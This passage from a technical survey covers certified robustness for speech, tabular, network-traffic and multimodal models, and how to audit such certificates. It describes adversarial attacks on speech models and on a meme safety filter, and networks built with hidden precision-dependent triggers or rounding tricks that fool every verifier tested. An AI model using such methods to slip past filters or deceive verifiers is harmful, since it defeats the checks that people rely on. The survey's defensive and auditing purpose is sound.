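Olivier and Raj also state this as a guarantee about the system's final transcript, but it doesn't hold for ROVER's output. Suppose 51 of 100 noisy transcripts each have a tenth of their words wrong, in different places, and the other 49 all contain the attacker's sentence. At each position, the correct word gets about 46 votes and the attacker's word gets at least 49. ROVER would return the attacker's sentence, although most of the transcripts are close to the correct one.

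They call certification computationally infeasible because it takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence, and they report no certified radii. But a thousand copies allow about two thirds of the radius that 100,000 do. The small radius is probably a greater obstacle than the computation. With σ = 0.02 and a thousand copies, all of them close to s, the certificate for ten seconds of speech at an RMS level of 0.1 covers only changes at least 58 dB below the speech.

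### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gives a method for certifying the final output of any model, provided there is a suitable measure of distance between outputs. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the original model's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre contains more than half of the noisy outputs for the original recording and for every altered one within the attacker's limit. For an altered recording, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap because their shares of the altered recording's outputs add up to more than one, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

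Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for some distances, so the method instead returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the bound to 3R. To find R, the defender draws fresh noisy copies and uses the Gaussian formula to calculate how many of their outputs the ball must contain.

To certify changes with an l2 length of up to σ/2, about 75% of 10,000 noisy outputs must lie within R of the returned one. If R is four word edits, the certificate guarantees that an attack of this size changes the final transcript by at most 12 edits. This is a weak guarantee for a 20-word sentence, and even a bound of one edit would allow an attacker to delete "not".

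The proof requires a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of word edits meets both conditions, but the word error rate isn't symmetric, because it divides by the length of only one transcript. Kumar and Goldstein mention audio-to-text systems as an application, but their main experiments are on images. For a face detector, they certified that the box around a face would keep at least 80% overlap with the original box at an l2 radius of 2σ.

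### Shaping the noise to match hearing

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, study models that listen and speak at the same time. They measure attacks relative to the masking threshold in each short time window and frequency band, so an attack at 0 dB is at the limit of audibility. At this level, attacks forced the undefended model to give a chosen response in 91.7% of trials.

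One method for certifying speech models adds noise to the vectors that the model's audio encoder produces, before they are rounded to a fixed set of codes. A separate language model sorts the spoken replies into nine kinds of response so that they can be counted as votes. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies, the method certified 47.0% of decisions at an l2 radius of 0.5 in the encoder's vector space. The largest radius it can certify with these settings is 0.616.

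The noise is stronger in directions where the encoder's vectors normally vary around the nearest code. An attack that moves a vector closer to a different code would therefore change the noise too, and the smoothing proof would no longer apply. For certification, Shamsaie and Modarressi fix the noise covariance, which sets the noise's strength in every direction. They allow either the covariance chosen for the clean input or a single covariance for all inputs. The first option has the same limitation as noise tuned to each image, so only the second protects a deployed system.

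They convert the radius into a limit on changes to the audio by dividing it by 3.7, an estimate of how fast the encoder's output can change. This estimate is the 95th percentile of slopes measured on 10,000 clips, so some slopes are steeper, and they call the conversion heuristic. The resulting certified limit is about −26 dB, or one twentieth of the amplitude at the masking threshold. They tested attacks between −20 and 0 dB, so even the weakest had about twice the certified amplitude.

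A model trained with this kind of noise but run without smoothing reduced the success rate of response attacks at 0 dB to 8.3%. This protection is much better than what the certificate offers, but it is unproven.

### Bound propagation through speech networks

In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) certify speech classifiers deterministically with a system called Prover. The attacker can change every audio sample by up to a fixed amount, which makes the perturbation set an l_infinity ball. They express this limit in decibels relative to the recording's loudest sample.

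The recordings first pass through a Fourier transform, squaring, frequency filters and a logarithm. The transform and filters are linear, so Prover's linear bounds handle them exactly. Prover bounds the square and the logarithm above and below with straight lines.

The classifier is an LSTM, whose update multiplies an S-shaped function of one uncertain value by another uncertain value or a function of it. Prover encloses each product between two planes. For the lower plane, it samples 100 points on the surface, finds the plane that fits most closely beneath them, and then lowers that plane by the greatest distance it still rises above the surface. This maximum can occur only at a corner or where a derivative is zero, so Prover can compute it exactly, and the random sampling doesn't weaken the proof.

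An optional refinement computes five valid planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the weighted average that gives the best final margin. For spoken digits at −70 dB, this doubled the number of certified clips. The table shows the share of correctly classified clips that Prover certified. Only the results for the 35 words use the refinement.

| Task | Limit | Intervals for the preprocessing | Linear bounds throughout |
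|---|---|---|---|
| Ten spoken digits | −90 dB | 61% | 86% |
| Ten spoken digits | −80 dB | 20% | 70% |
| 35 spoken words | −110 dB | – | 75% |
| 35 spoken words | −100 dB | – | 46% |

The networks classified 83.6% of digits and 80% of words correctly, so the certified shares of all clips are lower, about 72% for digits at −90 dB and 37% for words at −100 dB. The networks are small, with two LSTM layers of 32 or 50 units.

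These limits are very strict. A 16-bit audio file has 32,768 steps between silence and the maximum amplitude. At −90 dB, the attacker can change each sample by about one step in a recording that reaches full volume, and by less in a quieter one. At −100 dB, the limit is at most a third of a step. If the attacker has to submit a 16-bit file, the certificates for the 35 words cover almost nothing except the original recording.

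Smoothing seems to do better even for l_infinity. Dividing Park and colleagues' median keyword radius at σ = 0.02 by √16,000 gives 0.0005 per sample, for clips with an RMS level of 1. If the loudest sample is five to ten times the RMS level, this is −80 to −86 dB on the scale that Ryou and colleagues use. Both groups used Speech Commands recordings, but Park and colleagues had only 12 classes and a convolutional network, so some of the difference may come from the easier task.

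## Certifying models for tables and for inputs that mix numbers with categories

A row of a table can mix units and categories, unlike a sound recording, in which all the samples share one unit and an attacker can change each of them slightly. A loan applicant's row might contain an income in dollars, an age in years and a type of job, and the applicant may be able to misreport some of these but not others.

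### What an attacker can change in a row

Models usually receive a category as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the category that applies. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), the Adult census data, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has 105 columns after this coding, 99 of them for categories. Changing one category turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, which is an l2 distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. An l2 radius of 0.5 on the coded row therefore covers no change of category, though it covers many impossible rows, such as one with 0.7 for nurse and 0.3 for teacher.

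Attacks designed for images produce such rows too. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one to a table with a categorical column called State, and the attack returned code values as high as 247,739 where only 0 and 1 are possible. With one exception, the attacks in *TabAttackBench* changed the numbers but left the categories largely unchanged. A model can look robust in such a test even if changing a single category would flip its answer.

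Columns can also depend on each other, as a total depends on its parts. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) therefore scores attacks only on altered rows that satisfy rules inferred from the data. A certificate that also covers impossible rows is still valid, but its radius may be smaller because the model must be robust even on rows that no attacker can submit. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that certified methods often scale poorly to wide tables with many different constraints.

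Ignoring a dependence between columns can also make a certificate useless. Suppose a table includes the ratio of debt to income, and the certificate assumes that this column stays fixed. An applicant who misreports income also changes the ratio, so the altered row lies outside the certified set. The defender can avoid this by adding noise to the income before computing the ratio, which makes the calculation part of the base classifier.

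### Rescaling a column changes the ball

An l2 radius for a table has no meaning until we know the units. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and ages a standard deviation of 13 years. If both features are measured in standard deviations, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change income alone by up to $10,000 or age alone by up to 6.5 years. The same radius allows a change of only 50 cents or half a year if the features are measured in dollars and years.

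| Units of the two columns | Largest change to income alone | Largest change to age alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars and years | $0.50 | 6 months |
| Thousands of dollars and years | $500 | 6 months |
| Standard deviations | $10,000 | 6.5 years |

In the last row, an attacker who changes both columns equally can move them by about $7,070 and 4.6 years. Dividing each column by its standard deviation is usual but doesn't reflect what an attacker can do. An applicant might easily overstate an income by $10,000, while any identity document would expose a false age. It is better to scale each column by the largest change the attacker could get away with. This is equivalent to adding unequal noise to the columns, and the defender has to fix the scales before seeing the input row.

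Tables usually have few columns, which helps when the attacker's limit is in l_infinity. Converting an l2 certificate to l_infinity divides its radius by the square root of the number of columns, or about 4.5 for 20 columns. An l2 radius of 0.45, which Gaussian smoothing can often reach, therefore covers a change of up to 0.1 in every column. On an ImageNet photograph, the same limit would require an l2 radius of 38.8.

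### Exact certificates for decision trees

Decision trees are popular for tables and can be certified without noise. A tree tests one column at a time, for example whether income exceeds $30,000, until it reaches a leaf that holds an answer. The rows that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each column.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, certify a single tree by measuring the distance from the row to each box of inputs that the tree assigns a different answer. Each leaf has one such box. The smallest distance is the exact robust radius, and finding it takes time proportional to the size of the tree. They measure distance in l_infinity, but the distance to a box is just as easy to compute in l1 or l2. A defender can also check whether a box overlaps a one-sided set, such as the rows an applicant could produce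 by only overstating their income.

Most practical models add up the scores of many trees, which makes the problem much harder. Suppose a model approves a subsidised loan if the total score from two trees is positive. The first tree gives +2 to incomes above $30,000 and −1 otherwise. The second gives +2 to incomes of at most $40,000 and −1 otherwise. An applicant with an income of $35,000 scores 4. If the applicant can misstate their income by up to $10,000, either tree could give −1, so adding the two worst cases gives −2. But no income is both at most $30,000 and above $40,000, so the lowest possible total is 1 and the decision is robust.

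An exact check therefore must consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes share at least one point. If every two boxes in a combination overlap, all of them share a point, so checking pairs is enough. There can still be too many combinations to check, and the general problem is NP-complete. For K trees with n leaves each and d columns, Chen and colleagues bound the time by roughly the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With 100 trees of 8 leaves, this is about 2.6 million steps for two columns and about 10⁶⁴ for twenty.

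For larger models, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into groups, search each group exactly and add up the groups' worst scores. This gives a lower bound on the radius that still holds if the user stops the search early. For a robustly trained model that classifies handwritten digits with 200 trees, they certified 78% of images at an l_infinity radius of 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact solver based on integer programming.

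Stumps, which are trees with a single test, are easier to certify. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) cites an exact polynomial-time method for boosted stumps. An l_infinity attacker can change every column by the full allowed amount, so the defender can find the worst score for each column separately and add them up. An l1 or l2 attacker has to divide one allowance among all the columns, so this sum is too pessimistic.

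### Smoothing stumps without sampling

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies decision stump ensembles against l1 and l2 attackers by smoothing the stumps. Its novelty is calculating the vote exactly instead of sampling it.

The method first combines all stumps that test the same column into one step function. If a value lies 0.32 above a threshold and the noise has σ = 0.25, the noisy value stays above the threshold with probability Φ(0.32/0.25) = 0.90. The noise is independent across columns, so the columns' scores are also independent, and the method can add them one column at a time.

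Suppose three columns have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of scoring 1 and otherwise score 0, and the model outputs yes if the total is at least 2.

| Columns added | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.900 | – | – |
| First two | 0.020 | 0.260 | 0.720 | – |
| All three | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

The model outputs yes on 0.398 + 0.504 = 90.2% of noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, this gives an l2 radius of 0.32. The number of score combinations doubles with each column, but the number of different totals grows slowly. Reusing earlier totals in this way is a form of dynamic programming. Horváth and colleagues keep the number of totals small by rounding the stumps' scores to 100 levels.

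The certificate has no sampling error and no cap on the radius. In telling handwritten 1s from 5s, the average certified radius was a third larger than with 100,000 samples, and certifying each image took less than a millisecond. The table compares the certified accuracy of the boosted stumps with that of an earlier deterministic method for stumps, from *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020).

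| Data | Norm and radius | Earlier method | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | l1, 1.0 | 64.2% | 83.9% |
| Breast Cancer | l2, 0.7 | 60.6% | 82.5% |
| Diabetes | l1, 0.05 | 68.2% | 72.1% |
| Shoe images | l2, 0.4 | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | l2, 0.8 | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | l2, 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% |

The columns of the two medical tables run from 0 to 1, so an l1 radius of 1.0 on Breast Cancer lets an attacker move one measurement across its whole range. The radius on Diabetes allows a move of only a twentieth of the range.

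An ensemble of stumps adds up the effects of separate columns, so it can't express a rule such as "income matters only for applicants under 30". The method extends to a single deeper tree, but not to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees.

### Adding categories to the stumps

Horváth and colleagues add noise only to the numerical columns. For each categorical column, they calculate the most that switching to another category could move the score against the current answer. To account for an attacker who can change r₀ categories, they subtract the r₀ largest of these effects from every possible total score and recompute the vote. They then use this lower vote to compute the l2 certificate for the numerical columns. This was the first method to certify tree-based models against changes to both kinds of column at once.

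They tested it on Adult, which has eight categorical and six numerical columns, and on Credit, where the task is to predict whether a customer will default on a loan. Numerical columns in the data are measured in standard deviations. The table gives balanced certified accuracies, which average the results for the two classes so that the larger class doesn't dominate. Each figure is averaged over five splits of the data. The table's last column is for a model that uses only the categories.

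| Data and categories changed | No change to numbers | l2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Categories only, any l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% | 48.4% | 76.2% |
| Adult, 1 | 66.2% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Adult, 2 | 50.7% | 45.4% | 36.2% | 19.7% | 32.9% |
| Credit, 0 | 65.3% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Credit, 1 | 48.2% | 46.1% | 42.1% | 35.4% | 44.7% |

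Two trivial defences serve as baselines for these results. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% against any attack, and on Credit the method does no better than this once the attacker can change a category. A model that ignores the numerical features is immune to changes in them. On Adult, it does better than the joint model at an l2 radius of 0.25 when the attacker can't change the categories, and at 0.5 when the attacker can change one. The joint model is useful mainly against attacks that combine small changes to the numerical features with one changed category.

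The Credit results also depend heavily on the split. Horváth and colleagues' main results use a single split, on which the joint model reached 74.1% on unaltered rows, nearly nine points above the five-split average.

### Why two separate certificates don't simply combine

The stump method needs access to the model's structure. For other models, a defender could smooth the numbers with Gaussian noise and the categories with random replacements to obtain a separate certificate for each, but each certificate covers only attacks that leave the other part unchanged.

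Suppose a model reads one number and one yes-or-no category. We add Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the number and flip the category with probability 0.1, and the winning class gets 95% of the vote. If an attacker flips only the category, the class keeps at least 55%. If the attacker only moves the number by 1, the class keeps at least 74%. If the attacker does both, the class's share can fall to 24%.

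Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, explain this using the ratio of a noisy copy's probability under the altered input to its probability under the original. The worst classifier gives class A to the copies with the lowest ratios. In their counterexample, the noisy category can be a, with a ratio of 1, or b, with a much larger ratio M. The attacker shifts the number by r, and its noise has σ = 1. For a noisy number z, measured from its original value, the logarithm of the combined ratio is

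ln γ + r·z − r²/2,

where γ is the category's ratio. The worst classifier's cutoff for z is therefore lower by ln(M)/r when the category is b. No pair of separate cutoffs, one for the category and one for the number, can describe this classifier, so examining each part alone misses the joint worst case.

The ratios in the counterexample can't be 1 and M, because they must average to 1 under the original noise. The argument still works with valid ratios, such as 1/9 and 9 in the example with the flipped category, where the two cutoffs lie 4.4 apart.

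### One equation for both parts

With discrete noise alone, many noisy copies share the same ratio, so the knapsack bound moves in steps and usually has to split a group of copies. Gaussian noise on the numbers removes the steps, because copies with the same noisy category now have slightly different combined ratios. As the threshold t on the ratio rises, the share of copies below it grows continuously. Exactly one t gives the measured vote p_A:

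Σ p(c) · Φ( (r²/2 + σ²(ln t − ln γ(c))) / (σr) ) = p_A.

The sum runs over the possible noisy categories c. Here p(c) is the probability of c under the original noise, γ(c) is its ratio, and r is the l2 size of the change to the numbers. We can find t by repeatedly halving an interval. A similar sum then gives the smallest share that the class can keep after the attack. Delattre and colleagues prove that this share never increases with r, so only the largest allowed change needs checking. In the example, the share reaches one half at r = 0.14, compared with r = 1.64 when the category is safe.

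A defender can also get a valid joint certificate by applying the two known bounds in sequence. The category change lowers the guaranteed vote to 55%, and putting 0.55 into the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.13. The joint equation improves very little on that radius here, but it can improve more at other settings. For example, if the noise masks a changed token with probability 0.25, p_A is 0.95 and the class needs only 0.0046% of the vote, applying the bounds in sequence gives a radius of 3.07σ and the joint equation gives 4.40σ.

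For tables, it may be simpler to add noise only to the numbers. Changing one category in a row of the Adult dataset gives only 94 possible rows, and changing one or two gives 3,390. The defender can run a Gaussian certificate on the original row and each of these variants. If the predictions all match, the smallest radius applies to the numbers in every variant. This works for any model, though the certificates' failure probabilities add up.

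Delattre and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset with a linear classifier. With no category changes allowed, it certified over 30% of rows at an l2 radius of 1.9, and with two allowed, it certified none beyond 0.75. They describe the test as a sanity check, and it has little practical value. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a classifier that always predicts this is certified on about 75% of rows at any radius. The exact robust distance of a linear classifier can also be computed without adding noise.

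### A filter that reads text and images together

The method is more useful for text combined with images, where there are too many altered texts to check one by one. Delattre and colleagues certified LLaVA-Guard, which labels a picture and its text as safe or unsafe. They used memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but hateful together. The attacker can append tokens to the text and make a small l2 change to the picture. The filter blocks a meme if the model labels more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies unsafe, the same threshold as in the earlier knapsack certificates for prompts.

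The table gives averages over about 100 memes, out of 400, on which at least one method certified something.

| Noise added to | Average l2 radius for the picture | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token, so the two numbers in the last row describe different attacks. The average radius was 3.21 at the largest certified number of tokens for each meme.

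The low threshold accounts for much of the radius. At σ = 1.0, a picture gets an l2 radius of 3.91 even if the filter flags only half of its noisy copies, whereas an ordinary majority vote would give a radius of zero. As with prompts, a threshold this low is practical only if harmless memes almost never trigger the filter.

With five or more appended tokens, the method certifies almost nothing, even when the picture is unaltered. The noise replaces each appended token with probability 0.25, so it replaces all five in only about one in a thousand copies. The worst-case classifier can fail on all the other copies of the attacked text. To certify five tokens, the filter must therefore flag at least 9,998 of the 10,000 noisy copies of the original meme. Noise that replaces every appended token avoids this problem, and it certified eight tokens, the most tested, but for fewer memes.

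If the attacker can replace existing words, the average falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 when only the text needs protection. In the meme "Look how many people love you", changing "love" to "hate" can reverse the combined meaning of the image and text, so a correct filter shouldn't be robust to that change.

Delattre and colleagues also tested an earlier approach, which keeps a random part of the text and picture, and found that it certified none of 100 memes. The comparison seems unfair because they must have held the earlier approach to a stricter threshold. When it kept half of the text and half of the picture, the filter still flagged 12% of copies on average, far above 0.0046%. Their own certificate takes about 500 seconds per meme, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone.

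### Network traffic

Network intrusion detection combines most of the difficulties of tabular data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies language models that read the measurements of a network connection as text. It sorts these measurements into three kinds: those an attacker can set directly, such as the size of outgoing packets; those an attacker can influence only indirectly, such as the average time between packets in both directions; and those that depend on the remote computer or the network.

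The method adds noise only to the measurements that the attacker can set directly. Covering an l_infinity budget of 0.05 on k such measurements requires a certified l2 radius of at least 0.05·√k. The last two columns of the table show the share of connections that two 8-billion-parameter models classified correctly and certified at this radius, with σ = 0.25.

| Dataset | Measurements the attacker sets | l2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
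|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Conversion works reasonably well here because √k is at most 5.2. Larger budgets need more noise. With 200 noisy copies per connection and σ = 0.25, the radius can't exceed 0.456, but a budget of 0.15 needs a radius of at least 0.56.

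The study describes a direct l_infinity certificate using uniform noise as an open problem. A simple one follows from the overlap of two shifted cubes, but it is weaker than the l2 certificate for Gaussian noise converted to l_infinity. With 14 measurements, σ = 0.25 and a unanimous vote, the uniform-noise certificate gives an l_infinity radius of 0.038, compared with 0.122 for the converted Gaussian one.

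Training on noisy data mattered more than the choice of columns. On RT-IoT2022, the models certified under 4% at the required radius until each training example had four noisy copies instead of two. At an l2 radius of 0.05, LLaMA3-8B certified 76% on CIC-IDS-2018 with noise only on the attacker's measurements, and 57% when both training and certification used noise on all measurements. On HIKARI-2021, it certified 82% with noise only on the attacker's measurements and 99% with noise on all of them. The certificate with noise on all measurements also covers more attacks.

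The certificate doesn't cover some realistic attacks. It assumes that the indirectly controlled measurements stay fixed, but an attacker who delays outgoing packets also changes the connection's average timing. It also treats on/off flags as numbers. A real attacker can flip a flag, which is a change of at least 1, and no radius at σ = 0.25 covers that. The study still calls its certificate conservative for flags because a small l2 change can't flip one. Types of service are numbered from 1 to 66 in an arbitrary order, but the certificate treats services with neighbouring numbers as similar. Counting changed flags and services separately, as in hybrid smoothing, would fix the last two problems.

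Tree models might suit this task better. XGBoost, a standard program for building tree ensembles, certified 53%, 67% and 74% on the three datasets at an l2 radius of 0.05, without training on noise. The method of Chen and colleagues can also check its trees directly for l_infinity robustness, without noise or conversion, and can treat a flag as a column with two values.

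## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Some of the certificates above are weaker than claimed because of an error in the proof, noise that depends on the input, or an assumption about attacks on chat models. A user can find many of these problems by checking how the system handles an input, how it computes the radius, and what the reported figures measure.

### Whether the proof covers the whole system

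A smoothing certificate covers changes measured at the point where the system adds noise. Steps after that point, such as a denoiser, are part of the base classifier, but steps before it can enlarge the attacker's change. Suppose a system doubles an image's width and height by replacing each pixel with four copies, and then adds noise. Any change to the submitted file doubles in l2 length before the noise is added, so a certified radius of 0.5 covers only 0.25 in the file. A radius of three tokens may not cover even a single typo if the tokenizer turns it into several changed tokens. An auditor can check for such enlargement by altering submitted files and measuring the change just before the system adds noise.

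The deployed program may also differ from the network in the proof. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The results of other sums depend on the order of addition. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid such sums in a network that reads handwritten digits and used them to trigger wrong answers. On one graphics processor, a version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed one at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the version whose answers depend on precision.

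An auditor can find such differences by running the certified inputs through the production system and comparing the answers. Smoothing has an advantage here because its theorem allows any base classifier, even a random one. If the noisy copies run on the production system with its usual settings, the vote already includes these effects. But the answers for the copies must be independent. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, give an extreme example of a classifier that violates this condition by returning one class for its first million calls and another afterwards.

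Ordinary bugs in a certifier can do as much damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several in a published Lipschitz certifier. They took a digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. They wrote a replacement certifier and formally verified its code.

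Running an attack inside the certified radius tests a certificate and takes little compute. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, but an unusually small radius doesn't. For auditors who control the training, they also propose a harsher test, which gives a few training images wrong labels and then searches for small changes to those images that restore the right ones. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, changes of up to 8/255 restored the right label for 91% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while a standard attack of the same size succeeded on only 37% of ordinary images. A certificate could still be wrong even if neither test finds a counterexample.

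### Whether the arithmetic is sound

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched just inside certified radii for changes that alter the prediction. For linear digit classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, they found such changes for up to 23% of images. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the change that altered its prediction had a computed length of 333.6087764918924. When they also allowed for rounding in the length of the change, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%.

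A rounding error in the thirteenth decimal place hardly matters to a user, but the error grows with the size and number of the values, so subtracting a small safety margin doesn't always work. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear model for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

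They also report success rates of up to 21% against smoothed classifiers. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these rates and suspect sampling error, because the attack tried many candidates and judged each by a simple majority of noisy copies. The reported numbers support this explanation. At the highest noise level, raising the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 cut the success rate from 21% to 5%, and there is no reason for rounding errors to shrink like that.

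Voráček and Hein found a serious failure caused by rounding. Their example input is a single value, a = 210/255, or about 0.82. Adding noise to a on a computer rounds off some of the noise's final digits, while adding noise to 0 keeps them all. The base classifier subtracts a from the noisy value, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the noisy value it started with. The check succeeds for practically every noisy copy of a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, a simple confidence bound gives a certified radius of 1.26 around a, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound gives 1.9. Both radii are wrong, because the prediction is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

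They fix this by rounding each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level and drawing that level directly from exactly computed probabilities. The final digits then carry no information about the original. In the example, the certified radius falls to 0.6. For one CIFAR-10 model, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, and the time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all images shared one set of noise.

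Audio and tables need more care because their values may not lie on a grid. The system can round them first, but this reduces the certified radius. Rounding a clip of 16,000 samples to steps of 1/32,768 can move it by up to 0.0019 in l2. The original and the altered clip can each move that far, so the total loss can reach about half of the 0.008 median radius for spoken keywords at the weakest noise level. A finer grid would reduce the loss.

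For Lipschitz certificates, the risk of a false certificate depends on who supplied the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the formally verified certifier on ordinary 32-bit networks and found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. But a dishonest supplier can add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the next layer, which makes the rounding errors about a million times larger and hardly changes the network's accuracy. The certifier then certified 9,549 digit images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently.

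Murray's sound version subtracts a proven limit on the rounding error from the network's margin. Measuring the error with a 64-bit copy of the network recovers some of the loss. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. HIGGS is a tabular dataset of particle physics measurements.

| Data and l2 radius | Ignoring rounding in the network | Sound | Sound, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
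| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

The sound check certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Many large models run at that precision, so a buyer should ask which precision a certificate assumes.

### What the failure probability and the test set cover

The usual failure probability of 0.1% applies to each input separately. Over 500 test images, the chance that at least one confidence bound is too high can be as much as 39%. To get 0.1% for the whole set, the defender can divide the allowed error by 500, which barely lowers the largest certifiable radius. This remains valid if all the images share the same noise samples, although failures may then occur together. A deployed system has no fixed number of inputs to divide by, and at a million inputs a day, a 0.1% error rate allows up to a thousand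 unjustified radii daily.

The certificate also applies to the exact vote, while a deployed system counts a limited number of copies. Near the edge of the certified radius, the true vote may be almost tied, and a count of 100 copies can easily produce a different winner. The system should abstain when the count is close, because the certificate doesn't cover its answers if it never abstains.

Certified accuracy has its own sampling error. A result of 60% on 500 images has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Lipschitz certificates take milliseconds to compute, so Murray could test all 500,000 rows of the HIGGS test set, which reduced the margin to about 0.14 points.

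An auditor should also test the classifier on inputs that the supplier has never seen. Voráček and Hein used their rounding trick to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 known CIFAR-10 images, although every one of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They compare this to the car makers whose software detected emissions tests.

### Whether the radius has a useful size

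A certificate guarantees nothing if its radius is smaller than the smallest possible change to the input, as with the image and audio certificates that covered less than one step of the file format. In a table, the smallest change depends on the column. If ages are recorded in whole years and have a standard deviation of 13 years, a radius below 0.077 standard deviations covers no change in age.

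The radius can also be so large that it covers edits that change the right answer, as CluCERT's did for maths problems. An auditor can test for this by making such edits to certified inputs. If an edit falls within the radius, either the model gets at least one of the original and edited inputs wrong or the certificate is invalid.

### Whether an estimate has replaced the proof

Some recent methods avoid sampling by training or calibrating a substitute for the certificate that takes less computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a simple test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and sets the threshold on a held-out sample of inputs. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70% of images, with 1,950 runs of the network per certificate. With the substitute, 56% of images passed the test, which took one run, plus 50 runs to choose the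 label.

The remaining guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will have their prediction changed by an attack and still be approved. Since the system approves only 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false, and these could all be in one class. The guarantee covers any small change to an input, but the original must come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter may choose one that would be falsely approved. The guarantee doesn't cover a spammer, who also writes the original email.

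*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the smoothed vote from a single unaltered input. It then subtracts a calibrated safety margin from the prediction and converts the result into a radius. If the network predicts 0.95 and the margin is 0.05, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28σ. The certified accuracy was within 0.84 points of that from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 inputs the computation saved matched the computation used for training.

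Here too the guarantee holds only for a stated share of inputs drawn from the test distribution. A larger gap is that the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which is constant around a clean input, but the deployed system returns the second network's answer. An attacker's altered input no longer comes from the test distribution, so there is no guarantee that the two still agree on it. The second network is an ordinary one that runs without added noise, so an attacker may be able to fool it within the stated radius. Taking the answer from a vote over noisy copies of the input would close this gap but would take more runs.

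### Auditing a fictitious claim

Suppose a company sells a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The company claims 92% certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.2 standard deviations in each of 16 numerical columns. It used Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.25, 1,000 noisy copies per row, a failure probability of 0.1% and 400 test rows.

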